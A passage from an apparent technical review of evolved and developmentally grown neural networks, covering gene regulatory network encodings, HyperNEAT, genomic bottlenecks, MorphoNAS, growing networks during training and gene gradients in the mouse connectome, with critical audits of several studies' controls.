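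In *Gene Regulatory Network Evolution Through Augmenting Topologies*, Cussat-Blanc, Harrington and Pollack (2015) considered the performance of standard methods for evolving GRNs unsatisfactory and borrowed three ideas from NEAT: a special way of creating the first population, crossover that aligns corresponding genes, and the grouping of similar networks into species. The new algorithm outperformed both a standard genetic algorithm and evolutionary programming, an older method, in all four experiments, which covered three problem areas.

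Those experiments compared GRNs only with other GRNs, so the results don't show whether a GRN beats another kind of genome. They do show that the search method matters. A poor result for GRNs could therefore come from an unsuitable search method, both in older experiments and in any comparison that gives NEAT's refinements only to the other kind of genome.

High fitness does not guarantee the intended behaviour either. Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and Luga, in *Evolving Genetic Regulatory Networks for Online Neurogenesis*, used a related genetic algorithm to evolve GRNs that grow a simulated robot's controller, and reached near-perfect scores on a food-gathering task. Some robots followed their sensors to the food, while others ignored its position and swept the whole map, which scored about as well.

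### Where evolvability comes from

The evolution of evolvability seems puzzling because selection favours what helps now, and a better supply of useful mutations only helps later. Kounios, in a thesis at the University of Southampton, explains it by showing that short-term selection on the interactions between genes has the same effect as a simple form of associative learning in a neural network. If the environment repeatedly favours genomes in which two genes are active together, selection tends to strengthen the positive weight wᵢⱼ between them, and a later mutation that switches on one gene will then switch on the other. The weights thus reflect a regularity of past environments and help in new environments only if those share it, just as a trained network does well only on new examples that resemble its old ones.

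Draghi and Wagner (2008), in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model*, found such an effect in a simulation where evolution could change which traits each gene influences. A changing environment favoured the pattern of variation that maximised the population's ability to adapt.

In computing, Reisinger, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2005) had already proposed a test based on the same principle. They keep changing the fitness function but hold part of it constant, and measure how well a representation picks up the constant part. The test distinguished all three representations they tried. Reisinger and Miikkulainen (2006) then looked for the conditions under which evolvability emerges. They found that the genome must be able to alter how its own mutations translate into changes in the organism, and that those alterations must have a detectable effect on fitness.

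The textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes an experiment of this kind with strings of zeros and ones. The target string changes at intervals but is always symmetric. Besides the bits, each genome holds linkage values, which make mutations at two positions more likely to occur together. Over time, evolution links each position to its mirror image, and the population finds new targets faster. This is because mutations that change mirrored bits together keep a symmetric string symmetric, which leaves far fewer strings to search. With 20 bits, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible strings, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them are symmetric.

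A table of linkage values was enough to make these genomes more evolvable, without any gene regulation. Meyerson, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022) showed that ordinary computer programs and neural networks can also serve as highly evolvable genomes. Suppose a program outputs a string of ones if both a and b equal 1, and a string of zeros otherwise. One parent has a = 1 and b = 0, the other has a = 0 and b = 1, and both output only zeros. A child takes each value from a random parent, so it has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of inheriting both ones, which flips every bit of its output at once. If the genomes were the strings themselves, crossing two all-zero parents could only produce all-zero children. When the objective changed over time, such "expressive" genomes did better than standard approaches, in both theory and experiments, and did not lose their old solutions.

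Evolvability can rise even in a genome with almost no structure. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) gave each individual three numbers, its two coordinates on a grid of 401 × 401 cells and its probability of changing them. From time to time they wiped out all but five randomly chosen individuals. Descendants of the survivors that moved most readily then filled most of the empty grid, and after 15,000 generations the survivors of a recent extinction were on average about 50% more evolvable than a population that had never had one. In a second experiment, with simulated two-legged walkers, they mutated each controller 200 times and counted how many different places the offspring reached. This measure rewards variety, whereas the Nothello measure rewards offspring that remain good. A genome can do well on one and badly on the other, so a claim that an encoding is "more evolvable" means little without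 knowing which measure was used.

### Patterns computed from coordinates

A real embryo has to create morphogen gradients before its cells can detect their positions, but a simulation already has each cell's coordinates and can pass them directly to the genome. Kenneth Stanley used this shortcut in 2007 in compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN is a small network of mathematical functions that takes a position and returns what belongs there. Evolution combines different functions in the network's nodes. A Gaussian (bell curve) gives symmetry, a sine wave gives repetition, and a sine wave fed into a Gaussian gives repeating symmetrical shapes.

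HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to wire a neural network. The neurons sit on flat sheets, and for each possible connection the program gives the CPPN the coordinates of both ends:

w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).

Suppose evolution finds w = 2 exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²). Neurons directly opposite each other have a connection of strength 2, while a horizontal offset of one unit gives 0.74 and an offset of two units gives 0.04. The same local pattern repeats across the sheet, as in a convolutional network, although nobody designed it. HyperNEAT evolves the CPPN with NEAT's methods, so the function starts simple and becomes more complex.

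In checkers, where a piece moves by the same rules all over the board, HyperNEAT found good position evaluators much sooner than NEAT, and its evaluators won more often against randomised opponents. But many of the method's early test problems were as regular as a game board, so its successes may have depended on that regularity. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) examined this using three problems with adjustable regularity.

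Their main control was FT-NEAT, which evolves a network with the same number of neurons by the same methods but gives each weight its own gene. Few experiments on encodings are so well controlled. Where nobody knew the right number of hidden neurons in advance, they also ran standard NEAT.

The simplest problem asks evolution to copy a target network. If the evolving network's weights are Pᵢ and the target's are Tᵢ, all of them between −3 and 3, the score is

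Σ (6 − |Pᵢ − Tᵢ|).

When the target weights are all equal, a constant function reproduces them all, but FT-NEAT still has to find each value separately. When the target weights are random, no short function fits them. FT-NEAT can still correct one weight at a time, whereas almost any change to a CPPN disturbs many weights at once. The parts of this problem do not interact, so a second problem, called bit mirroring, added interactions. The third problem was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk.

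HyperNEAT's lead over the direct encodings grew with regularity on all three problems, and Clune and colleagues also found that its solutions generalised better. Its performance fell on irregular problems. They reduced the robot's regularity by making some of its joints faulty, so that the motor received a different command from the angle the network had requested. HyperNEAT did best with no faulty joints or one, but both direct encodings outperformed it with 8 or 12. An earlier experiment on a single problem had found a significant advantage only at very high regularity, whereas the 2011 results showed gains at intermediate levels too.

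HyperNEAT's gaits were also better coordinated than NEAT's. In some, all four legs moved together, and in others, three moved together while the fourth did the opposite. HyperNEAT could thus produce a pattern with an exception, but it could not produce enough exceptions when the problem had many. Clune and colleagues therefore developed HybrID, which uses HyperNEAT to find the overall pattern and a direct encoding to adjust individual weights. HybrID matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and beat it on problems with some irregularity. *Data from: Improving HybrID* (2018) describes most real-world problems as mostly regular with some irregularities. Clune and colleagues suggested that in nature, learning might add the exceptions to a pattern set by genes.

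HyperNEAT also requires the engineer to decide where the hidden neurons sit. A later version, ES-HyperNEAT, places them where the CPPN's pattern varies most. On a maze with rewards along the way, it succeeded in 95% of 20 runs, compared with 45% for the original. One ES-HyperNEAT solution had 40 hidden neurons and 256 connections, all generated by a CPPN with 18 connections. The original encoding was just as indirect, so the difference in success rate came from a design choice within HyperNEAT.

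Results outside this family support the same conclusion but are less specific. In a University of Liverpool thesis, Butterworth tested three types of indirect encoding and found that each outperformed direct baselines on at least one of the problems considered, though an encoding could still have done worse than the baselines on most of them.

### Small networks that generate large ones

The genomic bottleneck algorithm of Shuvaev, Koulakov, Zador and colleagues replaces evolved functions with a trained network. Each neuron in a large network, the p-network (for phenotype), has a label. A much smaller g-network (for genome) takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Training adjusts the g-network until the p-network it generates performs well. That p-network then starts with whatever ability the g-network encodes and can go on learning through ordinary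 training.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. At three orders of magnitude, a genome of about 1,000 numbers would generate a million weights. Before any training, the generated networks could come close to the accuracy of fully trained ones. Accuracy on the original task mainly shows that the weights were highly redundant, since the g-network that generates them had been fitted to that task. Transfer to new tasks is better evidence that the compressed genome holds something of general use. The generated networks adapted better to new tasks and datasets on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

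Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to memory tasks. The network receives a stream of zeros and ones. In the parity task it has to output whether the last n bits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n from 2 to a limit N. In the matching task it has to compare the latest bit with earlier ones. The network starts with one module of 20 to 80 neurons. Each time accuracy passes 98%, N rises and the program adds a copy of that module to handle the new value of n. The copies share their internal and input connections, and only the connections from one module to the next vary. The experiment compared two ways of setting these connections. In one, gradient descent trained each weight directly. In the other, it trained a g-network that computes each weight from the indices of the source neuron,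 the target neuron and the module. There were eight runs for each combination of method and module size.

Both methods reached N = 40, which requires 39 modules and 38 sets of connections between them. With 80 neurons per module, the direct method has to train 38 × 80² = 243,200 connection weights. This is about 80 times the number of parameters in a g-network of the size used in the experiments, which has roughly 3,000, with three layers of 16 neurons and ten numbers to represent each index. With 20 neurons per module, the direct method has 15,200 weights, about eight times as many as the corresponding g-network has parameters. The g-network reduces only the number of stored parameters. It still has to generate every connection weight, and the computer still has to run the whole large network.

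The generated weights were also far more regular. Hamidi and colleagues broke down each 80 × 80 table of connections into simple patterns and counted how many were needed to reproduce 90% of the table. Three to seven were enough for the generated tables, compared with about 40 for a random table. Corresponding connections in different modules had average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. So the tasks did not require complicated wiring, even though they were demanding for a network's memory.

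When the researchers added random noise to the connections, the generated networks kept more of their accuracy, mainly in modules of fewer than 60 neurons. The noise had the same absolute size for both methods, but their weights differed in scale, so the generated networks may have done better because their weights were larger and the noise disturbed them proportionally less. Both kinds of network also tolerated noise better as modules grew, but the experiment fixed the total noise in each table of connections, so larger modules had less noise per connection. At a given noise level, each weight in an 80-neuron module received on average a quarter as much noise as in a 20-neuron one.

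The g-networks also trained less reliably. Depending on their random starting values, some started improving quickly, while others stalled for a while first. The direct method largely avoided these stalls.

Training every weight directly is a weak baseline for a method meant to save parameters. Seven patterns in an 80 × 80 table take 7 × (80 + 80) = 1,120 numbers to store, and engineers routinely train tables restricted to a few patterns, for example when they adapt large language models. A fairer baseline would have trained such restricted tables with the patterns shared between modules. Copying one table to every module would not be a suitable baseline, because Hamidi and colleagues had found in earlier work that this failed.

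### Whether gene regulation itself helps

Most of the gains in these experiments come from compression and regularity, and ordinary weight-generating networks provide both. Mainstream machine learning uses these networks, called hypernetworks, without reference to genes. One hypernetwork generated the weights of a deep image classifier with far fewer trainable parameters and only a small loss of accuracy. The g-network of Hamidi and colleagues is also a hypernetwork. It computes each weight in a single pass and has no equivalent of one gene switching another on or off.

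| Experiment | What it compared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reisinger and Miikkulainen, Nothello | GRN rules with NEAT and with feature weights | Gene regulation, but also indirectness, number of parameters and loops |
| Cussat-Blanc and colleagues | Three ways of evolving a GRN | The search method |
| Clune and colleagues | HyperNEAT with FT-NEAT | Indirectness |
| Hamidi and colleagues | Generated weights with directly trained ones | Indirectness |

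None of these experiments isolates the effect of gene regulation. Only the Nothello experiment compares gene regulation with anything else, and too many other factors varied at the same time. Isolating the effect would require comparing two indirect encodings with the same number of parameters, the same search method and the same kind of finished network, where only one lets genes regulate each other.

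The two-cell illustration shows why this control matters. Without any regulation, D and N respond to the morphogen separately, with sums of 10M − 5 and 5 − 10M. The near cell has D at 0.98 and N at 0.02, and the far cell has D at 0.05 and N at 0.95. One cell still divides and the other still becomes a neuron, but the genome needs four numbers instead of seven. If a cell's fate depends only on its position, a function of position works as well as a gene network and needs fewer numbers.

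Self-promoting genes allow two cells in the same place to behave differently because of what happened to them earlier, which a fixed function of coordinates cannot do. Gene regulation is therefore most likely to outperform a hypernetwork on problems where a network must grow in stages, respond to changing signals or repair damage.

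## Controlled experiments on networks that grow

Some researchers have tested networks that grow from a single cell. Others take a more practical approach, adding neurons to ordinary networks during training.

### Early growth from one cell

The neurons in Astor and Adami's 1998 system have no built-in learning rule, so in its classical conditioning example a hand-written genome supplies one. When bell and food coincide, a gene makes one cell release a protein, and the amount still present determines how strongly the bell alone triggers the response. The association fades as the protein diffuses away. The two signals reach this cell by paths of different lengths, so a chain of other proteins delays one signal to compensate. The example shows that growth rules can express this kind of learning, but because a person designed the genome, it doesn't show whether a search could find one like it.

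In *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise*, Raghavan and Thomson (2019) grew a pooling layer, a component engineers already use, in which each unit collects signals from one small patch of the layer below. A single cell divides sideways to fill the first layer, and some of its descendants divide upwards to form the second. First-layer cells excite near neighbours and inhibit distant ones, so random noise sets off waves of activity, much as in the retina before an animal opens its eyes. Each second-layer unit starts with links to every first-layer cell. Only the most strongly driven unit responds at any moment, and it strengthens its links to the active cells. Because a wave covers one patch at a time, each unit ends up linked to its own patch.

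They then trained a simple classifier to read MNIST digits from the second layer's output, using 10,000 training images and 11 grown networks. Accuracy was 90% with grown layers, 90.5% with hand-made ones and 88% with random wiring. The hand-made layout was only 2.5 points better than random wiring, and growth recovered 2 of those points. The researchers also disabled some first-layer cells, and the patches formed again without those cells.

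### MorphoNAS, step by step

*MorphoNAS* grows a whole controller. It starts with one progenitor cell, the counterpart of a stem cell, on a grid whose opposite edges join. Each time step then repeats the same sequence:

1. Every cell adds morphogens to its own square, at rates that differ between progenitors and neurons.
2. The morphogens spread to neighbouring squares, each in its own pattern.
3. Morphogens suppress one another. If one at concentration c inhibits another with strength α, it multiplies the other's concentration by 1 − αc.
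4. A progenitor divides if the morphogen level passes one threshold, becomes a neuron if it passes another, and otherwise waits.
5. Each neuron's axon climbs towards higher concentrations. If it meets another neuron where the concentration is high enough, the two connect.
6. The new connection gets the weight w = max(0.01, c/(1 + d)), where c is the concentration at the target neuron and d is the distance to it.

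With c = 0.8 and d = 3, for example, the weight is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Connections then compete, and a target with a larger share of the local morphogen gets a larger weight. One evolved genome divides cells above 0.599 and turns them into neurons above 0.570. Its third morphogen inhibits its first with strength 0.292, so a concentration of 0.5 cuts the first by about 15%. After 215 steps on a 20 × 15 grid, this genome produces 31 neurons and 87 connections. The cells have no internal gene levels, so the system tests growth by morphogens more than gene regulation.

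In the first experiment, evolution had to match a target network's number of neurons, number of connections and number of neurons without inputs, but not its wiring. There were 20 targets with 8 to 31 neurons, and 341 of 400 runs succeeded. For 11 of the targets, all runs succeeded, but for the three with the most connections, only 25–40% did.

The second experiment used CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 500 time steps. In 94 of 100 runs, the starting population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect controller, so no evolution was needed. This result reflects how easy the task is more than any benefit of growing networks. Declan Oller and colleagues had found that over 3% of networks with random weights can balance the pole, as *MorphoNAS* acknowledges. At a 3% success rate, all 500 random networks would fail only about once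 in four million tries.

In 89 of the runs, the successful network filled the 10 × 10 grid with 100 neurons. When the researchers penalised connections, 72% of runs ended with six or seven neurons. CartPole needs four input neurons and two output neurons, so a network of six has no hidden neurons.

### Letting the grown synapses change

The original system freezes every weight once growth ends. Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew 50,000 networks from random genomes of 54 numbers and let their synapses change during use. At each step, the connection between neurons with activities xᵢ and xⱼ changes by

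Δw = ηxᵢxⱼ − λw.

A positive η gives Hebb's rule, and a negative η weakens connections between neurons that are active together. If η = −0.01, λ = 0.01, both activities are 0.8 and the weight is 0.5, the weight falls by 0.0064 + 0.0050 = 0.0114.

How a network grew affected its performance more than any later change. Only 4.7% of the networks kept the pole up for an average of at least 200 steps with frozen synapses. Plasticity hardly helped the rest, but it did help networks that were already fairly good. Those averaging 350 to 450 steps gained another 61 steps when the researchers chose the best of 75 settings for each network. Using a single setting for all of them eliminated 86% of that gain. Negative values of η usually worked better, probably because they keep weights from growing without limit.

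Plasticity also let the networks adapt to unexpected changes. At step 200, the researchers either doubled gravity or made the pole ten times heavier, and switched plasticity on only then. This still gave about two-thirds of the benefit of having plasticity on throughout.

Evolution did not exploit this. Medvid and colleagues made 180 evolutionary runs on CartPole and on Acrobot, in which a controller swings up a two-jointed arm. Adding η and λ to the genome never raised the final fitness. When the arm's lower half doubled in mass partway through, populations with evolvable plasticity typically needed ten generations to reach a fitness that the others reached in three. The search found layouts that coped with the change without any learning.

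To test the effect of growth itself, Medvid and colleagues took the 2,362 competent CartPole networks and built five random networks to match each one's number of neurons and connections. Only 0.56% of the random networks were competent, against 4.7% of all the grown networks. The layout may not be the cause of this 8.4-fold difference, because the weights also differed. The random networks' weights were drawn uniformly from 0.01 to 1, whereas the grown networks' weights depend on distance and morphogen levels. Medvid and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which they could have removed by moving each grown network's weights onto random wiring. They also made no comparison with NEAT or HyperNEAT. Only 1.5% of the grown networks averaged 475 steps or more, the usual pass mark, compared with Oller's 3% for random weights, although the two set-ups differ.

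### The same small program in every node

In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) replaced simulated chemistry with small, trainable neural networks. Their design extends the neural cellular automaton, in which every cell of a grid repeatedly applies the same small network to its neighbours' states. Here the cells are the nodes of the growing network, and each node's state is a short list of numbers.

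In each cycle, nodes pass their states to their neighbours for enough steps for information to cross the whole network. A small network then takes each node's state as input and determines whether that node replicates. A new node connects to its parent and to the parent's neighbours. Another small network sets the weight of each connection from the states of the nodes at its two ends. In one CartPole run, a single node grew to 2, 4, 5 and then 10 nodes in four cycles.

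Najarro and colleagues trained these programs both by evolution and by gradient descent. Their evolutionary method, CMA-ES, samples 512 candidates per generation and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. Gradient descent required some design changes. In that version, the network starts with every input connected to every output, passes signals only forwards, and adds one node every second step.

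| Task | Training | Parameters in the program | Nodes in the grown network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, a basic logic function | Evolution | 14 | 4 | Solved |
| CartPole | Evolution | 162 | 10 | 500 of 500, solved |
| Lunar Lander | Evolution | 868 | 16 | 116, where 200 counts as solved |
| CartPole | Gradient descent, trial and error | 11,223 | 31 | 500 of 500, solved |
| Lunar Lander | Gradient descent, trial and error | 11,445 | 37 | 130, not solved |
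| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Gradient descent, copying recorded behaviour | 11,889 | 56 | 29, against 43 for an earlier system that also copied |
| MNIST, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels | Gradient descent, labelled images | 13,739 | 98 | 93% |

Neither method solved Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land gently on changing terrain. The evolved controller landed well on many attempts, but its scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 124. More growth did not help the gradient-trained version, which scored 130 with 37 nodes and 110 with 77.

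The programs were also larger than most of the networks they built. The MNIST network starts with 64 × 10 = 640 connections and gains two with each of its 24 new nodes, for a total of 688. A program of 13,739 parameters is about 20 times that size, whereas a genomic bottleneck requires the program to be smaller than the network. Najarro and colleagues expect networks that grow for longer to become larger than their programs, since a program's size stays fixed.

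With only one growth step, the MNIST network scored 13%, barely above guessing. A network with just those 640 connections usually gets most digits right when trained in the ordinary way. The grown network therefore probably scored low because the program could not yet set good weights, rather than because it had too few neurons.

Later versions addressed other weaknesses. Nisioti and colleagues (2024) found, according to Medvid and colleagues, that nodes must stay different from one another during growth for the network to work as a controller. They preserved these differences by giving nodes a fixed internal state and letting them inhibit their neighbours. Plantec and colleagues (2024) let networks add and remove connections while performing a task, so that experience could shape the wiring, whereas the 2023 programs grow the same network regardless of what happens to it.

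*BraiNCA* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2026) trains a cellular controller to play Lunar Lander, with 256 cells that share one rule and vote on which engine to fire. Between 77% and 88% of runs reached a score of 260 in wind, though a single landing with that score was enough for a run to count. The best layout placed the cells for each action in separate zones arranged in a T. Adding long-range connections to the standard square grid lowered the success rate from 84% to 77%. Layout therefore matters, but people chose all of these layouts, and Pio-Lopez and colleagues leave growing the long-range connections to future work.

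### Auditing an 85-neuron result

*Structure as Computation* (April 2026) makes the most striking claim for growth, that developmental rules produce circuits that learn exceptionally quickly. Its simulated cortex produces 5,000 cells, of which only the 85 mature neurons form the circuit. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), this circuit reads 92% of MNIST digits correctly.

Most of the circuit did not grow. The 784 pixels of each image reach the 85 neurons through 784 × 85 = 66,640 trained weights, and another 850 trained weights connect the neurons to the ten possible answers. Growth supplies only the fixed 85 × 85 matrix between them, which has 7,225 entries. If x is the image, the 85 neurons compute

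h = ReLU(xW_in + ReLU(xW_in)W),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W_in holds the trained input weights and W is the grown matrix. If every entry of W is zero, this reduces to h = ReLU(xW_in), an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 85 neurons. The grown weights are never negative and the author scales each row to add up to 1, so W only adds to each neuron a weighted average of activity in the circuit.

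The paper omits the obvious control, which is to delete W and train the rest. Instead, the author says without citing a source that standard networks of this size need 5 to 10 epochs to reach 90%. Other published results make that doubtful. In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, Jin and Li (2026) trained ordinary networks on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels in a new random order. Networks with three layers of 300 neurons averaged 93% over the first 20 tasks, even though the score includes mistakes they made while still learning each task. Those networks are larger, but the random wiring of Raghavan and Thomson reached 88% with only a simple classifier trained on 10,000 images. A score of 92% after 60,000 images is therefore not evidence of an exceptional circuit.

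The same 85 neurons reached 41% accuracy after one epoch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and levelled off near 50%. That is also within the usual range for small fully connected networks. The trained input layer in this experiment has 261,120 weights.

The paper's count of 200,400 synapses among the 85 neurons does not fit its matrix, because it amounts to nearly 28 synapses for every entry. Several synapses could join the same two neurons, or the count could include other cells, but the author does not explain the mismatch.

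The link to biology is weak too. The gene rules come from mouse data on 15 genes, each recorded as on or off at 10 time points. A rule for one gene can depend on two others. Fifteen genes form 105 pairs, and each pair allows 16 logical rules, so there are up to 1,680 candidates per gene. A random rule would match all ten time points with probability 1/1,024, so one or two candidates would fit perfectly by chance. This is a rough figure, because many candidates overlap and a condition on timing excludes some. But the author accepts any best-scoring rule that matches more than 60% of the time points, and ten points are far too few to identify the real regulators.

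The paper's main evidence that growth matters is a comparison with a random circuit that has the same number of synapses. Both circuits started at chance, but the author reports that the random one "fails to exhibit the rapid learning phenomenon". The paper gives neither the random circuit's accuracy after training nor the number of runs. The failure is surprising because the trained input and output layers should learn the digits with almost any moderate matrix between them. Scaling may explain it. If the author did not rescale the random matrix in the same way as the grown one, each neuron would sum more than 2,000 signals instead of averaging them, which could easily disrupt training. Until someone repeats the control with equal scaling, and also runs the circuit without W, the result is no evidence that growth helps.

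### Adding neurons during training

Engineers can add neurons to an ordinary network without simulating an embryo, but they have to decide when to add them, where to put them and what weights to give them.

The simplest trigger for growth is a fixed schedule. *Topological derivative approach for deep neural network architecture adaptation* (2025) offers one, along with an automatic version that uses a score on held-out data to determine when to add a layer. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) lets gradient descent adjust the number of neurons, with each neuron fading in or out smoothly, though its example has at most nine hidden neurons.

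*NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) grows a layer only when two signals are both high. The first is the share of the layer's neurons that respond independently of each other, which shows whether the layer has spare capacity. The second estimates how strongly the task depends on the layer's existing weights. If a layer of 40 neurons has an independent share of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.85, it gains 40 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 4 neurons. Accuracy was lower when layers grew on either signal alone, on a fixed schedule, or when the error stopped falling.

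This method also determines where to add neurons, since each layer has its own signals. Tasks with differently scrambled pixels mainly enlarged the first layer, which has to learn new features for each task. Tasks that paired different digits enlarged the second layer more. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) avoids choosing a layer by adding neurons to every layer and letting the network prune those it does not use.

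New neurons can disrupt a trained network by sending it meaningless signals. Raghunathan and colleagues set the new neurons' outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output is unchanged at first. Another method copies an existing neuron and splits its outgoing weights between the two copies, which also preserves the output. A new neuron that does no harm may still not become useful. *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (2025) addresses new neurons that stop contributing after a few epochs by having them briefly share weights with established ones.

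Growth is most useful when a network has to learn a series of tasks. To limit forgetting, Raghunathan and colleagues add a penalty to the training error,

½s Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is a weight's value after the previous task, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it, and s sets the strength of the penalty. As tasks accumulate, more weights become costly to change, and a fixed network gradually loses its ability to learn. New neurons start with Fᵢ = 0 and are free to change.

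Jin and Li model their method on the embryo, where neurons compete for limited survival factors. Every layer receives the same fixed amount of a "nutrient", and each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributes to its input. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to the input of a neuron with one unit of nutrient, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 units. Every 100 training updates, neurons with plenty of nutrient may divide, and those with too little die. Without the fixed total, the networks in all 15 runs on one long series of tasks grew until they reached the storage limit.

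Both groups compared their growing networks with fixed ones of similar or larger size. Jin and Li also used both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, a version that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Tasks | Growing network | Fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues: 10 with scrambled pixels | 79.4% (49,200 parameters) | 73.3% (54,900 parameters) |
| Raghunathan and colleagues: 5 with rotated digits | 74.9% (42,900 parameters) | 75.2% (54,900 parameters) |
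| Raghunathan and colleagues: 5 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | 86.3% (105,000 parameters) | 85.4% (111,000 parameters) |
| Jin and Li: 800 with scrambled pixels, Adam | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| Jin and Li: 2,000, mostly recurring content, Adam | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Jin and Li: the same 2,000, SGD | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Growing the network helped most when each task scrambled the pixels in a new way, and helped little or not at all when tasks had more in common. Raghunathan and colleagues also ran 50 scrambled tasks, and their growing network beat a fixed network that started at the growing network's final size. But the growing network still ended with only about 48% accuracy across all the tasks, and they expect a much larger fixed network would have done better.

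Growing a network can save a lot of computation. In Jin and Li's scrambled-pixel tests with Adam, one growing network settled at about 75 neurons per layer and reached 93.1%. Ordinary networks needed 400 neurons per layer and eight times the computation to reach 92.5%. These figures are based on parameters in use and exclude the computation needed to manage the nutrient, so the saving in running time may be smaller.

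Jin and Li also applied the method to a trained network that had moved to a narrower range of images. With Adam, the network shrank until it used 24% of its original computation, and it was 1.0 point more accurate on common images than the ordinary network. Replacing the same number of neurons at random gave no gain, so the choice of neurons mattered. With SGD, the network matched the ordinary network using 31% of the computation but lost 5 points on rare images. Deactivating starved neurons instead of deleting them reduced that loss to 2.8 points, using 39% of the computation.

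The choice of optimiser mattered more than growth in this test. The ordinary network scored 93.9% on the common images with Adam and 96.1% with SGD, while the best growing network with Adam reached about 95.1%. Part of the gain from growth came from repairing damage that SGD had largely avoided.

Evidence from other kinds of learning is more limited. *Growing with Experience* (2025) reports that adding layers as an agent progressed helped it learn to play MiniHack, a dungeon game, and to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but describes these experiments as initial.

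### Size, difficulty and equal budgets

All of these networks are small. The largest controllers that *MorphoNAS* grew from one cell for CartPole have 100 neurons, and the largest network in Jin and Li's 800-task test with Adam reached 1,488 hidden neurons. Acrobot is the hardest control task that networks grown from a single cell have solved. In experiments by Medvid and colleagues, 87 of 5,000 random genomes produced networks that passed it. Neural Developmental Programs did not solve Lunar Lander.

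None of the single-cell systems has beaten a fixed network of the same size that received the same amount of training. The grown pooling layer came closest, half a point behind the hand-made one. Networks that add neurons during training have beaten fixed networks in such comparisons, but mainly on long series of dissimilar tasks, where nobody can know the right size in advance. Those results support adding capacity when it runs out, which can be done without a genome or growth from a single cell.

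## What measured brains and brain simulations show about biological complexity

Programmers wrote the growth rules in those experiments, or short searches found them. Neuroscientists can instead start with a real brain that has already grown. Some look for the rules behind its wiring. Others copy the wiring into a computer to see how much of the animal's behaviour the simulation reproduces.

### Reading the rules back from an adult brain

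In 1963 the neuroscientist Roger Sperry proposed that growing axons recognise their targets by chemical gradients, an idea called chemoaffinity. Later work on the visual system supported it. Cells in the retina make different amounts of a receptor called Eph depending on their position, and cells in the brain area that receives their axons make different amounts of ephrin, the molecule that binds to Eph. An axon settles where the ephrin level suits its Eph level.

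Koike, Nakae and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients*, looked for similar gradients across the whole mouse brain. Their method, SPERRFY, combines two public maps of the adult mouse brain. One gives the activity of 763 genes in 213 brain regions, and the other shows which regions send axons to which. The researchers condensed the gene data into 50 summary patterns. The regions belong to 13 large divisions, such as the thalamus and the cerebellar cortex, and the analysis covered only the 2,213 connections between regions in different divisions.

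For a connection from region s to region t, SPERRFY computes two numbers:

P(s) = a₁x₁(s) + a₂x₂(s) + … + a₅₀x₅₀(s)

Q(t) = b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + … + b₅₀x₅₀(t)

The x values are the strengths of the 50 gene patterns in that region. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights a and b that maximize the correlation between P and Q over all the connections. Plotted across the brain, P forms a gradient for the sending regions and Q forms a matching gradient for the receiving ones. The technique also finds further pairs, and Koike and colleagues kept the best five. They predicted a connection wherever the sender's and receiver's values were close enough across all five pairs combined.

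SPERRFY ranked a connected pair of regions above an unconnected pair 88% of the time on data held out from the fitting. Guessing would score 50%, and ranking pairs by the distance between their regions scored about 70%. When the researchers shuffled connections across the whole brain, SPERRFY found almost nothing. When they shuffled connections only within each pair of divisions, the first two gradients remained and the other three weakened. The first two therefore reflect the brain's large-scale layout, and the other three reflect finer detail.

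A further control weakens the link to particular genes. Koike and colleagues replaced the real gene maps with artificial ones that were equally smooth but otherwise random, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%. Most of the predictive power comes from having enough smooth patterns to combine. The closest match to the second pair of gradients comes from the Eph and ephrin families, as expected from Sperry's theory, but the method alone provides only weak evidence that any given gene guides axons.

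A score of 88% also falls well short of a reconstructed wiring diagram. The 213 regions in 13 divisions allow at most about 42,000 directed connections between divisions, and only about one in twenty of these exists. At this level of accuracy, a threshold that detects 80% of the real connections typically also misclassifies about 20% of the absent ones as real. The result would be roughly 1,800 correct predictions and up to 8,000 false ones.

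SPERRFY does not grow anything either. Its five pairs of gradients need only 500 weights, but it also needs the gene patterns in all 213 regions, which a growth program would have to produce. The maps are of adult brains, whereas axons find their targets mainly during development. The analysis also shows only correlation, not cause.

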